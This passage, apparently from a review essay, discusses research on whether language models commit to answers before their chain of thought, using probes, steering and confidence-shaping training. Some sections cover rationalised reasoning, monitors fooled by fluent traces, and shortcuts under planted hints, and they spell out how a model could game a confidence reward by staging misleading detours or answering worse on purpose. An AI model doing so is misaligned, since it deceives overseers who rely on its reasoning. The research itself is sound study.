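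Wang and colleagues also scored each trace by its average confidence in the final answer plus the average rise per step:

score = average of (p₀, …, p_k) + (p_k − p₀) / k

A trace with a confidence of 0.9 throughout scores 0.90, while one that climbs evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 in four steps scores 0.70, so the score tends to favour early answers. Picking the highest-scoring of five traces improved accuracy over a majority vote by less than one point on average for each dataset. Confidence early in a trace therefore seems to contain some information about whether the answer is right.

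A correct answer is limited evidence that the trace is sound. On a set of school science questions, about 21 per cent of all correct answers, not only early ones, came with at least one reasoning error, according to GPT-4. In the examples Wang and colleagues examined, confidence in the final answer often fell sharply at the faulty step. They trained a small classifier on these changes in confidence and resampled any trace the classifier rejected, which raised the share of error-free traces from 62 to about 76 per cent.

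### Finding the answer in the activations

A probe uses activations from an ordinary run, so it doesn't need text added to force an answer. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a revision of their study of pre-committed answers, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a few stated facts. "Yes" was sometimes option A and sometimes option B, so the probe could not have identified the answer by predicting only the letter.

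Cox and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They then averaged the activations over training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

w = average activation before "yes" − average activation before "no"

A new question scores high if its activation points in a direction similar to w, and the AUROC measures how well these scores separate questions the model later answers "yes" from those it later answers "no". The researchers also replaced the traces for 50 correct answers per model and task, either with dots or with a similar trace that implied the opposite answer. The ranges in the table cover the five models.

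| Task | Probe AUROC | Average accuracy gain from reasoning | Answers changed, trace removed | Answers changed, wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models usually had an answer before reasoning, except in logical deduction, where they worked it out in the reasoning trace. The exception is doubtful because reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the probe did well. Within logical deduction, the probe also worked best for Gemma 2 9B, the model that gained most from reasoning (from 65 to 90 per cent).

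On logical deduction, three models changed at most 2 per cent of their correct answers when the trace was removed, although the probe scored only about 0.7 for them. They could evidently reach those answers without the trace, even if the probe could not detect them. On sports, the probe scored 0.96 for Gemma 2 9B, yet the model changed 52 per cent of its answers without the trace. It got 78 per cent of these questions right when asked directly, so the dots that replaced the trace may have confused it.

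The anachronism results are the most informative because the probe predicted the answers almost perfectly in advance, but a wrong trace still overturned more than half of them. The wrong traces did not state the opposite answer, so the models were responding to the contrary reasoning, not just copying a conclusion.

### An answer, or a feature of the question?

A probe might detect that a sentence about a soldier using an iPhone at Iwo Jima is odd compared with an ordinary war story. The probe could then predict a "yes" even if the model worked out its answer later.

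The probe's high AUROC is some evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Gemma 2 2B answered only 77 per cent of the anachronism questions correctly, so a probe that perfectly detected real anachronisms, and nothing else, would score roughly 0.8 at predicting the model's answers. The actual probe scored 0.997. If Cox and colleagues scored it against the model's answers, as their description implies, it must have predicted most of the model's mistakes too, which means it tracks the model's answers more closely than the correct ones.

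Cox and colleagues concede much of the objection. They think the direction represents a general concept such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", rather than "my answer is A". They also think it is reasonable to call that concept the pre-committed answer when it is active and settles the question, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

As support, they list the vocabulary words closest to each direction, which include "impossible" for anachronisms. But for Gemma 2 2B, most of the closest words look unrelated to the task, such as "heavy" for anachronisms and "marriage" for sports.

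A probe could also succeed by recognising particular questions. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) checks for this in probes that predict how a model will respond to a corrupted trace. Keeping all continuations of a question together, in either the training data or the test data, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. This rules out memorised questions as the main explanation for these probes' accuracy, but the probes could still rely on broader features that many questions share.

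### Steering the answer

If w only correlates with the answer, pushing the activations along it should change no more answers than any other push of the same size. Cox and colleagues tested this on questions that the models had answered correctly. At every token the model wrote, they added a multiple of w to the activations at one layer:

new activation = old activation + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers always pushed towards the wrong answer, and compared the results with those from random directions of the same length at right angles to w.

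Steering along w often flipped more than half of the answers. Random directions also flipped many, levelling off near 50 per cent, as expected if the model is so disrupted that it guesses between yes and no. A flip rate of 50 per cent is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the rate for w has to be compared with the rate for random directions. Cox and colleagues found that w flipped more answers than random directions did in every model and task. The difference was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which random directions affected much less. The flip rates exclude replies without a readable answer, which were common under strong steering.

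They then had GPT-5-mini judge whether each flipped trace contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed. The shares below come from a random sample of 200 traces that they used to check the judge's consistency.

| Kind of reasoning | Premises | Conclusion | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | At least one false | Follows | 24% | Mel finished above Ada, so Ada finished above Mel and came first |
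| Non-entailment | True | Does not follow | 20% | Limes are the cheapest fruit, so it is implausible that limes are the cheapest |
| Hallucination | At least one false | Does not follow | 54% | The model misstates what the clues are about, then rejects a statement that they support |

(The judge called the other 2 or 3 per cent sound, which must be a mistake, since all the answers were wrong.)

The paper's abstract mentions confabulation and non-entailment, but hallucination was more common than the two combined, and it increased with steering strength. The same pattern would appear if steering simply damaged the model's reasoning. Cox and colleagues reply that a confabulated trace needs a false premise that fits the wrong conclusion, which a damaged model would be unlikely to produce. This is a fair point, but it applies to only a quarter of the sample. The comparison with random directions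 is better evidence because it covers all the flips.

Steering might also change the answer indirectly, by changing the text first. Cox and colleagues argue against this by pointing to non-entailment, where the reasoning stays correct but the answer flips. They are probably right that steering can affect the answer without going through the text, but this doesn't establish that the model chose its answer early. They steered the activations at every token after the prompt, including those just before the answer, but not at the last prompt token, where the probe had found the answer. A closer test would change only the state before the first word and then let the model write without further steering.

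*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) has a stronger control. Linear probes could predict, before any visible reasoning, whether reasoning models would call an external tool. Steering along a direction taken from those early activations affected both the decision and the length of the reasoning. The control, a true-or-false direction from an unrelated logic task with activations of similar size, changed none of the decisions. Still, whether to use a tool may be more obvious from the request than the answer to a hard problem is.

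The results of Cox and colleagues do not carry over well to gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model they tried. Probes on this model scored above 0.9 only on the anachronisms task, and even there steering worked hardly better than using random directions. The researchers suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the reasoning trace and depend more on its text.

### Large reasoning models and an outside reader

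Boppana and colleagues found that much larger reasoning models can also have an answer at the start. They tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from partial traces, using the probes and forced answers described earlier and a third method. In the third method, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the question and the text so far, and it had to name the option the model seemed to be heading for or reply that the text did not show one yet.

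On MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU that mainly requires recall, probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the outside reader reached similar accuracy only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all the methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model is already confident in an answer internally but keeps writing as if it were still deciding.

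To measure this, they divided traces into twentieths, calculated how fast each method's accuracy was rising in each part, and averaged the difference:

gap = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy|

Suppose probe accuracy rises evenly from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole trace and the reader's from 0.30 to 0.90. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the gap is 0.50. If the probe instead rises from 0.30 to 0.90 and the reader from 0.25 to 0.87, the gap is only 0.02. The actual values were:

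| Model | Questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for R1. GPT-OSS 120B still has a substantial gap on the hard questions, about half as large as on the easy ones, so the claim that hard questions produce genuine reasoning fits R1 much better than it fits GPT-OSS 120B.

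The measure compares slopes, so it misses any constant difference between the reader and the probe. If the reader scored 0.4 below the probe throughout the trace, the gap would be zero. The reader was also instructed to abstain when in doubt, so if abstentions counted as misses, some of the gap on MMLU-Redux reflects this caution. Going through the options one by one is not a claim that the model is undecided, so "performative" may be a harsh word for some of these traces.

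For R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probes predicted the final answer 88 per cent of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. Identical probes trained on random labels managed 28 per cent, about chance, so the real probes were not solving the questions themselves. The failure of single-token linear probes might help to explain the weak results for gpt-oss-20b, since Cox and colleagues also used single tokens. The comparison is loose, however, because Cox and colleagues always probed the same position in the prompt, while the probes used by Boppana and colleagues had to work anywhere in a trace.

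Larger models tended to have the answer ready sooner. The same average was 55 per cent for a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73 per cent for one with 32 billion, and 88 per cent for R1 itself, which has 671 billion.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) raises a problem that random labels don't address. A probe placed in the middle of a trace may respond to the option the model is about to mention, whether or not that option will be the final answer. The paper found that a strong signal for the final answer in Qwen3-8B was not evidence of when the model had committed to it. It recommends training a second probe to predict the next option mentioned, and planting a known signal in the activations before concluding from a failed probe that there was nothing to find. The problem is probably smaller at the start of a trace that reviews the options in order, because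 the next option mentioned will often be A.

### Backtracking in confident and unconfident traces

If R1 has its answer from the start on many easy questions, phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" might not reflect real reconsideration. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark each step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. They then separated out the traces in which the probe gave the final answer at least 0.9 throughout, which were 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux.

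The steadily confident traces had 0.020 of these turning points per step, and the others had 0.045. For GPT-OSS 120B, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The phrases seem to reflect uncertainty, since pure habit would probably produce similar rates in both groups.

Boppana and colleagues go further and say that turning points occur almost exclusively in responses with large shifts in confidence, but their own rates don't support that. Combined with the overall rates for each model, they imply that about 15 per cent of R1's turning points and 10 per cent of GPT-OSS's fell in the steadily confident traces. The other group also isn't limited to traces with large shifts, since a trace with a steady confidence of 0.7 would belong to it.

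Turning points do not reliably mark when confidence shifts. Boppana and colleagues looked for turning points within ten steps of a 20-point change in the probe's confidence. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a change as elsewhere on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS 120B, the turning points seemed to come before the changes. The pattern also depended heavily on the window size.

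### How strongly the model favours its direct answer

So far an early answer has been either present or absent, but a model can favour one slightly or overwhelmingly. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied the effects of this in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They measured the strength of the direct answer by its entropy, divided by the maximum possible for n options, so that 0 is complete certainty and 1 is none:

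normalised entropy = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln n

Because entropy ignores which option is correct, they also calculated what they call empirical difficulty:

difficulty = ln p(most likely wrong option) − ln p(correct option)

If one of five options has a probability of 0.9 and the others have 0.025 each, the normalised entropy is 0.29 whichever option is correct. The difficulty is −3.6 if the most probable option is correct and 3.6 if one of the others is.

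Wan and colleagues looked for effects of a model's direct answer on both steps of explain-then-predict, writing the trace and using it to answer. Most of their analysis covers Mistral 7B on common-sense questions. When its direct answer was strong, the model wrote shorter traces that focused on explaining one option, stated a conclusion more explicitly and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. Four other models also read each trace and voted on which answer it supported. The stronger Mistral's direct answer was, the more often the trace supported it.

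For the second step, they measured how much the trace raised the probability of the answer that followed. The increase depended on whether the trace was relevant, explicit and sufficient to answer the question, though less so when the direct answer was strong than when it was weak.

Wan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias in people, but most of the correlations would also appear without any bias. An easy question can produce a confident direct answer and a short, one-sided explanation because there is little to say for the other options. They also calculated many of the correlations on averages over groups of questions, which makes a relationship look stronger than it is for single questions. Mistral usually stayed wrong after reasoning if it had been confidently wrong before, which is stronger evidence of bias, but a model that lacks a fact when it answers directly will probably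 also lack it when it reasons.

In their best experiment, one model is given another model's trace. They selected questions on which the first model's direct answer conflicted with the trace and the trace contained enough information to answer. The table shows how often the first model gave the answer that the trace supported, grouped by how strong its direct answer was.

| Reader | Writer | Questions | Strong | Medium | Weak |
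|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | Mistral 7B | General common sense | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | General common sense | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Social situations | 42% | 43% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Social situations | 38% | 57% | 70% |

The reader's preference can't have shaped a trace that another model wrote, so this is fairly good evidence that a strong direct answer reduces a trace's influence. In the trace-swapping study described earlier, Chen and colleagues found that differences in accuracy depended almost entirely on which model wrote the trace. They used all questions instead of only the conflicts, and many of their traces ended by naming an option, which probably explains most of the difference between the two findings. Resisting a trace is not always a mistake, and the results don't show how often the reader's own answer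 was correct.

If the bias comes from recalling facts selectively, reasoning should help more when the model is given the facts. Wan and colleagues tested this on a set of yes-or-no questions. The benefit of reasoning rose from 3.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama, but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo.

### What reasoning can do when an answer already exists

A model can use reasoning to check an answer it already favours, and sometimes to correct it. In one trace that Boppana and colleagues describe, R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe's leading answer was the output that the older Python 2 would give, and its confidence reached 90 per cent after R1 had gone through the options. At step 38 R1 considered the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's leading answer switched to another option.

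Such corrections seem to be rare on easy questions. Stopping R1 on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. But reasoning can be worthwhile even if it usually leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without reasoning, and reasoning corrects nine of the errors and spoils one right answer. The answer stays the same on 90 questions, so those 90 traces look unnecessary, yet accuracy rises by eight points. To skip only those traces, one would need to know beforehand which ten answers would change, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell in advance whether a question is simple.

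A trace may also record a short computation. A model that can give the answer to 17 × 6 at once may still write that 10 × 6 is 60, 7 × 6 is 42 and the total is 102. These lines let a reader check the answer, but they may not match how the model computed it internally.

In longer computations, however, the model usually hasn't worked out the answer before it starts writing. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) used probes on artificial multi-step arithmetic problems and found that models mostly worked out the results after they had begun to write. Changing the written steps also changed the final answer. This agrees with the earlier result from Garcia's small model, which could rarely answer after its first step.

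### Why a flat confidence curve is ambiguous

Lewis-Lim and colleagues assume that a model's confidence should change noticeably during the trace if the reasoning matters. On an easy question, though, confidence may already be near its maximum, so confidence that stays flat is compatible with either an honest explanation or a rationalisation.

Suppose two models are asked whether a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima is an anachronism, and both give "yes" a probability of 0.99 before reasoning. Both then write that the battle took place in 1945 and that the iPhone appeared in 2007, and the probability stays at 0.99 throughout. The first model's answer depended on those dates, while the second model answers "yes" whenever a war story mentions a brand name and added the dates afterwards. Their confidence curves are identical, and removing the explanation would change neither answer.

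Changing the question could distinguish the two models. If the soldier uses a Zippo lighter, a brand that already existed in 1945, the first model should answer no, while the second would still answer yes.

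## Whether early commitment goes with bad reasoning, and training against it

A flat confidence curve is ambiguous, but early commitment might still be a useful warning sign if the reasoning that follows it tends to be worse. Gai and colleagues (2026) report that premature confidence, their term for committing to an answer early and spending the rest of the trace justifying it, predicts flawed reasoning. They also train models to become confident more gradually. The training seems to help, but the link to flawed reasoning is weaker than it looks from their main figures.

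### Sorting traces by their confidence curves

Gai and colleagues cut each trace at eleven points, from 0 to 100 per cent of its length, and make the model answer at each cut. The share of answers at each cut that match the model's own final answer gives a confidence curve. They summarise the curve by Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between cut position and confidence. They classify a trace as prematurely confident if ρ is below a threshold, such as 0.4, and as progressively confident otherwise.

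Because ρ depends only on the order of the values, it is a poor guide to when a model commits, as three invented curves show:

| Confidence at the eleven cuts | ρ | Class at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0.90 to 1.00 | 1.00 | Progressive |
| 0 before reasoning, then 1 at every cut | 0.50 | Progressive |
| 1 at six cuts, 0 at the next four, 1 at the end | −0.60 | Premature |

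The first model strongly favours its final answer from the start, and the second settles on its answer within the first tenth of the trace, yet both count as progressive. The third switches away from its answer and later returns to it, but counts as premature.

### Counting the flaws

Gai and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to find flaws in the traces. It split each trace into single statements and compared each one with the question and the earlier statements, checking for misreadings, ignored evidence, contradictions and conclusions that did not follow. The traces came from four benchmarks: CSQA (common sense), GPQA (graduate-level science), LSAT (logic puzzles from a law school admission test) and MuSR (murder mysteries and other long puzzles).

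On CSQA, prematurely confident traces had an average of 0.47 critical flaws, meaning flaws that directly affect the final answer, compared with 0.17 for progressive traces. On GPQA and MuSR, prematurely confident traces had only about 1.1 times as many as progressive ones, and on MuSR the progressive traces had more at some thresholds.

| Benchmark | Premature | Progressive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
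| CSQA | 0.43 | 0.14 | 3.1 |
| GPQA | 2.14 | 1.90 | 1.1 |
| LSAT | 4.75 | 3.71 | 1.3 |
| MuSR | 0.79 | 0.73 | 1.1 |

The large difference on CSQA seems to come mostly from wrong answers. Gai and colleagues give percentages instead of counts, but their percentages at several thresholds fit a sample of 197 traces, divided like this at a threshold of 0.4:

| Traces with at least one flaw | Premature | Progressive |
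|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2 of 20 | 7 of 147 |
| Wrong answers | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |

If these counts are right, the monitor found a flaw in every wrong answer, and the premature group had more flaws largely because a third of its answers were wrong, compared with an eighth in the progressive group. Among correct answers, the monitor found flaws in 10.0 per cent of the premature group and 4.8 per cent of the progressive group, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about three times in ten. On GPQA, flaws appeared in 71.4 per cent of correct premature traces and 56.8 per cent of correct progressive ones, but with the threshold moved to 0.5, the rates are closer, at 64.5 and 61.0 per cent.

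The premature group's low accuracy is odd, because Wang and colleagues found that answers that stay the same throughout a trace are right more often than answers that change. On CSQA, the group therefore probably includes many traces in which confidence wavered or fell, like the third invented curve.

When DeepSeek-R1 was the monitor, it also flagged more premature traces than progressive ones on CSQA (30.0 against 20.4 per cent), but the difference was smaller than with the other monitor. R1 flagged about 90 per cent of traces on GPQA and LSAT and all of them on MuSR, so the standard for a flaw evidently differs between the two monitors.

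AI monitors that agree may be making the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that their ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. A monitor may also miss flaws in a polished rationalisation. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that fluent reasoning easily sways weak judges, and that high-quality but misleading reasoning can fool strong ones. Missing these flaws could hide a real link between early commitment and bad reasoning.

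### An answer that contradicts its reasoning

One CSQA question asks what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The options are going to jail, crying, finding god, a guilty conscience and problems. The model wrote that murder does not prevent someone from going to jail and probably causes it. It dismissed the other options as less relevant, then chose going to jail. The benchmark's answer is finding god. The monitor flagged the contradiction and the lack of a good reason for rejecting finding god.

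The model may have favoured jail from the start because jail is closely associated with murder, in which case its argument did not change the answer. It may also have failed to account for the word "prevent". In either case, the contradiction could lower ρ, because an answer forced just after the sentence about murder causing jail might well differ from the final one, and confidence in the final answer would then dip. A flaw can therefore put a trace in the premature group even if the model had no early preference.

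Many flaws don't require an early preference. In an LSAT example, the model placed eight musical compositions in order and described one as fifth when it was seventh. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) gives a rough idea of how many errors involve early commitment. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answered multiple-choice questions about images, the wrong option took a lasting lead by the midpoint of the reasoning in 33.8 per cent of cases and later in the rest.

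### A test without an AI judge

Nobody appears to have repeated the flaw study. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a paper on unsupported claims by models with access to tools, cites Gai and colleagues only in passing. The closest independent test is *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It classifies a trace as a shortcut if its answer passes with a hint or loophole present but fails without it, so no AI has to judge the reasoning.

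The researchers created shortcuts on mathematics problems in three ways. They added a claim to some prompts that a Stanford professor favoured the correct answer, trained a model on questions whose index number was the answer, and trained it with a faulty checker that also accepted any number divisible by five. For Qwen2.5-3B, they drew eight forced answers after each step and averaged their agreement over the trace. This measure separated shortcut traces from others with AUROCs of 0.70, 0.92 and 0.94 in the three settings. On code problems, AUROCs ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. A GPT-4o monitor that read the traces had a lower F1 score, which combines missed shortcuts and false alarms, than a related measure based on the entropy of the first token of a forced answer. This was true in all three mathematics and all three code settings.

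These results support the idea that early confidence can reveal that a model took a shortcut. But the hints stayed in the context when the model had to answer, so a model that copied a hint would be confident wherever its reasoning was cut off. The researchers also kept only hard math problems, which removed most cases where a model is confident early because the question is easy. Early confidence on an easy question isn't a flaw, and these experiments don't show that the measure can distinguish it from confidence that comes from a shortcut.

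### Progressive confidence shaping

Gai and colleagues build their training method on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight traces, and each gets a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of a trace is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight are correct, those two have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of a trace more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative.

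Progressive confidence shaping adjusts this advantage. It cuts each trace at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of its length and forces an answer at each cut. On Countdown, an arithmetic game, it draws ten answers per cut and records the share c that are correct. On the mathematics and science tasks it reads the probability of the correct answer directly. It then multiplies the six values by decreasing weights and adds them up:

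score = 0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀

new advantage = old advantage − η × score

The coefficient η sets the strength of the adjustment, which applies to every token in the trace. A negative score is therefore a bonus.

| Share of correct forced answers at the six cuts | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.70 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.90 |
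| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.90 |

The weights add up to zero, so a trace that has the right answer from the start gets neither a penalty nor a bonus. The largest bonus goes to a sudden jump halfway through rather than to a steady climb. This may suit how models reason, since Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *Confidence Leaps in LLM Reasoning*, dispute the common assumption that confidence builds gradually.

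The flaw study measured agreement with the model's own final answer, but the training measures agreement with the correct one. Gai and colleagues made this change partly to reuse the existing answer checker and partly to give credit to wrong traces that come close to the solution. A model that settles on a wrong answer immediately and keeps it to the end therefore scores zero, although this is arguably the worst case of premature confidence.

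### Gains in accuracy

The table compares ordinary GRPO with the shaped version. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. DAPO contains math problems, here limited to ones the model usually failed before training. SciQA contains multiple-choice science questions. "Best of 64" is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Task | Model | Ordinary | Shaped |
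|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easy | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Countdown, hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| AIME 2025, best of 64 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| DAPO, hard problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% |

The gain of 42 points on hard Countdown may be due in large part to a weak baseline. The ordinary model solved 19.1 per cent of the problems in one attempt and only 24.0 per cent when given 128 attempts, so it was probably giving much the same answers each time. Elsewhere the paper reports the ordinary model's accuracy as about 30 per cent.

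Part of the gain probably comes from the credit for partial progress. When all eight traces fail, every ordinary advantage is zero, so the model can learn only from the new score. Gai and colleagues tested this by applying the score only to correct traces, and accuracy still rose by 24 points. But η was only 0.01 on this task, so the score could change an advantage by at most 0.009. The ordinary training run may have been unstable, since such a small adjustment had so large an effect. Repeating both runs with other random seeds would show how much of the gain is reliable.

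AIME has 30 problems, so the gain there is two more solved problems. The gains on DAPO and SciQA are smaller than on hard Countdown but more convincing, because they appear in several models.

The share of hard Countdown traces with a flaw fell from 93.5 to 45.5 per cent. Most of this fall comes from better accuracy, because the monitor automatically counts a wrong final expression as a flaw. The fall among correct answers is better evidence that the reasoning itself improved. Among these, the share with a flaw fell from 23.5 to 9.2 per cent on hard Countdown, and from 58.3 to 43.4 per cent for the smallest model on SciQA.

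### The test of faithfulness

Gai and colleagues also added misleading hints to mathematics problems and counted how often the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning mentioned them. Shaping raised the rate from 15.2 to 22.2 per cent on AIME and from 5.4 to 8.2 per cent on GSM-Hard, a set of school problems with awkward numbers. They take this as a sign of more faithful reasoning.

The detector searched for wording such as "professor" or "the hint". In a check of 50 flagged traces, more than 95 per cent did mention the hint, but the check could not measure how many mentions the detector missed. The rates also include traces that mention the hint and reject it. A model that ignores a hint has no influence to report, so a fair test would count only the answers that the hint changed. Even after shaping, most traces never mentioned the hint.

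### Model size and difficulty

According to Gai and colleagues, premature confidence grows with both model size and task difficulty. They explain its level after training by two factors, reasoning utility and reasoning accessibility. Reasoning utility is how much accuracy a model gains by building confidence gradually. To estimate it, they train one model to build confidence gradually and another to commit early, then compare their accuracy. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model produces traces with gradually building confidence early in training. When either factor is high, training favours gradual reasoning.

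As problems get harder, the model produces fewer gradual traces, so accessibility falls. Utility first rises, because harder problems require real reasoning, and then falls once the model fails with or without it. The evidence is two pairs of Countdown tasks. In the pair with similar utility, the task with higher accessibility ended up with less premature confidence, and in the pair with similar accessibility, the task with higher utility did. Two pairs are weak evidence, and accessibility is just an earlier measurement of the score it is supposed to explain.

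This seems to conflict with Boppana and colleagues, who found more real deliberation on harder questions, especially in DeepSeek-R1. Some of the conflict comes from the measure, which gives zero both to a model that never finds the correct answer and to one that had it from the start, so failure can look like premature confidence. The ordinary model's average score was −0.276 on easy Countdown and −0.018 on hard Countdown. If failed traces scored about zero, correct traces averaged about −0.35 on easy Countdown and −0.09 on hard, so failure accounts for only part of the difference.

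The rest may depend on whether the model can solve the problem. A small model that rarely succeeds may learn to guess. In one example, a Countdown model wrote a single false equation and stopped reasoning. R1 can often work through a hard science question, so its reasoning can help it find the answer.

On hard questions, a model can also deliberate and then keep writing at length after its answer has settled. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found that on harder benchmarks, 32 to 67 per cent of reasoning tokens came after the last change in the forced answer. By contrast, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that on multi-digit arithmetic, models could sometimes give the right answer at the prompt but generally did not settle on it until near the end.

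The effect of model size agrees better with other work. Among untrained base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones committed early more often on chemistry questions, perhaps because they knew more of the answers. Shaping raised SciQA scores by 4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points respectively, so the gains did not grow steadily with size. The 8-billion-parameter model gained the most, but its ordinary version did worse than that of the 4-billion-parameter model.

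### Learning to look undecided

A rising curve is not proof of real reasoning. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *PACR*, had already rewarded steps that raise the probability of the correct answer. Among traces with correct answers, they found that confidence rose at more of the steps when GPT-5 judged the reasoning coherent. They also prove that if a model writes its next step already knowing the correct answer, the expected change in log probability is

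E[ln p(answer | steps so far, new step) − ln p(answer | steps so far)] ≥ 0

They present this as a justification for rewarding rising confidence. But a model would also produce a rationalisation by writing steps when it already has the answer, so the theorem implies that a rationalisation tends to raise confidence too.

A model could also earn the bonus by hiding that it can answer a question correctly without reasoning. If it doesn't hide this, its forced answers are correct at all six cuts and the trace scores zero. If it instead opens with a misleading argument and corrects it halfway, the values might be 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. The score is then −0.4, which earns a bonus. The model could earn a larger bonus by becoming worse at answering directly, since this would also lower the first value.

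*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes a similar problem. A model rewarded for correcting a flawed first answer can exploit the reward by making its first answer worse. The researchers saw this happen and added a check for it. In the final comparison, the accuracy of first answers did not fall.

Rewards based on entropy might encourage the same behaviour. *ETR* (2026), for example, rewards a downward trend in next-token entropy, which a model could produce by starting with needlessly uncertain text.

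Gai and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that their models learned such a trick. Staged detours would probably have added contradictions, but the monitor found fewer flaws in correct traces. Comparing the accuracy of direct answers before and after shaping would be a better check. If that accuracy fell while accuracy after reasoning rose, part of the model's bonus might have come from worse direct answers.

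## Why a shift in confidence does not show that an explanation is faithful

Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as a true account of how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that about 22 per cent relied on this assumption for a method or a safety argument. A rise in confidence after the model writes its reasons does not show that the assumption is true, because confidence could rise just as much if those reasons had played no part in producing the answer.

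### From a narrower distribution to its cause

One prompt that Lewis-Lim and colleagues used asks where one would find magazines alongside many other printed works. The options are a doctor, a bookstore, a market, a train station and a mortuary, and the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is the train station. Suppose that a model gives the train station a probability of 0.40 when it answers directly. It then writes that stations have kiosks with magazines, newspapers and paperbacks, and the probability rises to 0.97. The argument that these reasons produced the commitment has five premises:

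1. The answer distribution is narrower after the explanation than it was for the direct answer.
2. The answer was still open when the model began to write.
3. The content of the text narrowed the distribution, and not just the presence of more tokens.
4. The content that mattered was the reasons, and not a conclusion stated alongside them.
5. Nothing that the text leaves out shaped both the reasons and the answer.

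If all five are true, the stated reasons produced the commitment. Comparing the distributions before and after the explanation shows only that the distribution narrowed.

The model may have settled on the train station before it wrote anything. A direct probability of 0.40 doesn't rule this out, because nearly all continuations might end at the station even if the model often gives a different answer when forced to answer at once. The sentence about kiosks would then be a rationalisation, but the model's confidence in the station when forced to answer could still rise as it wrote more text supporting that answer.

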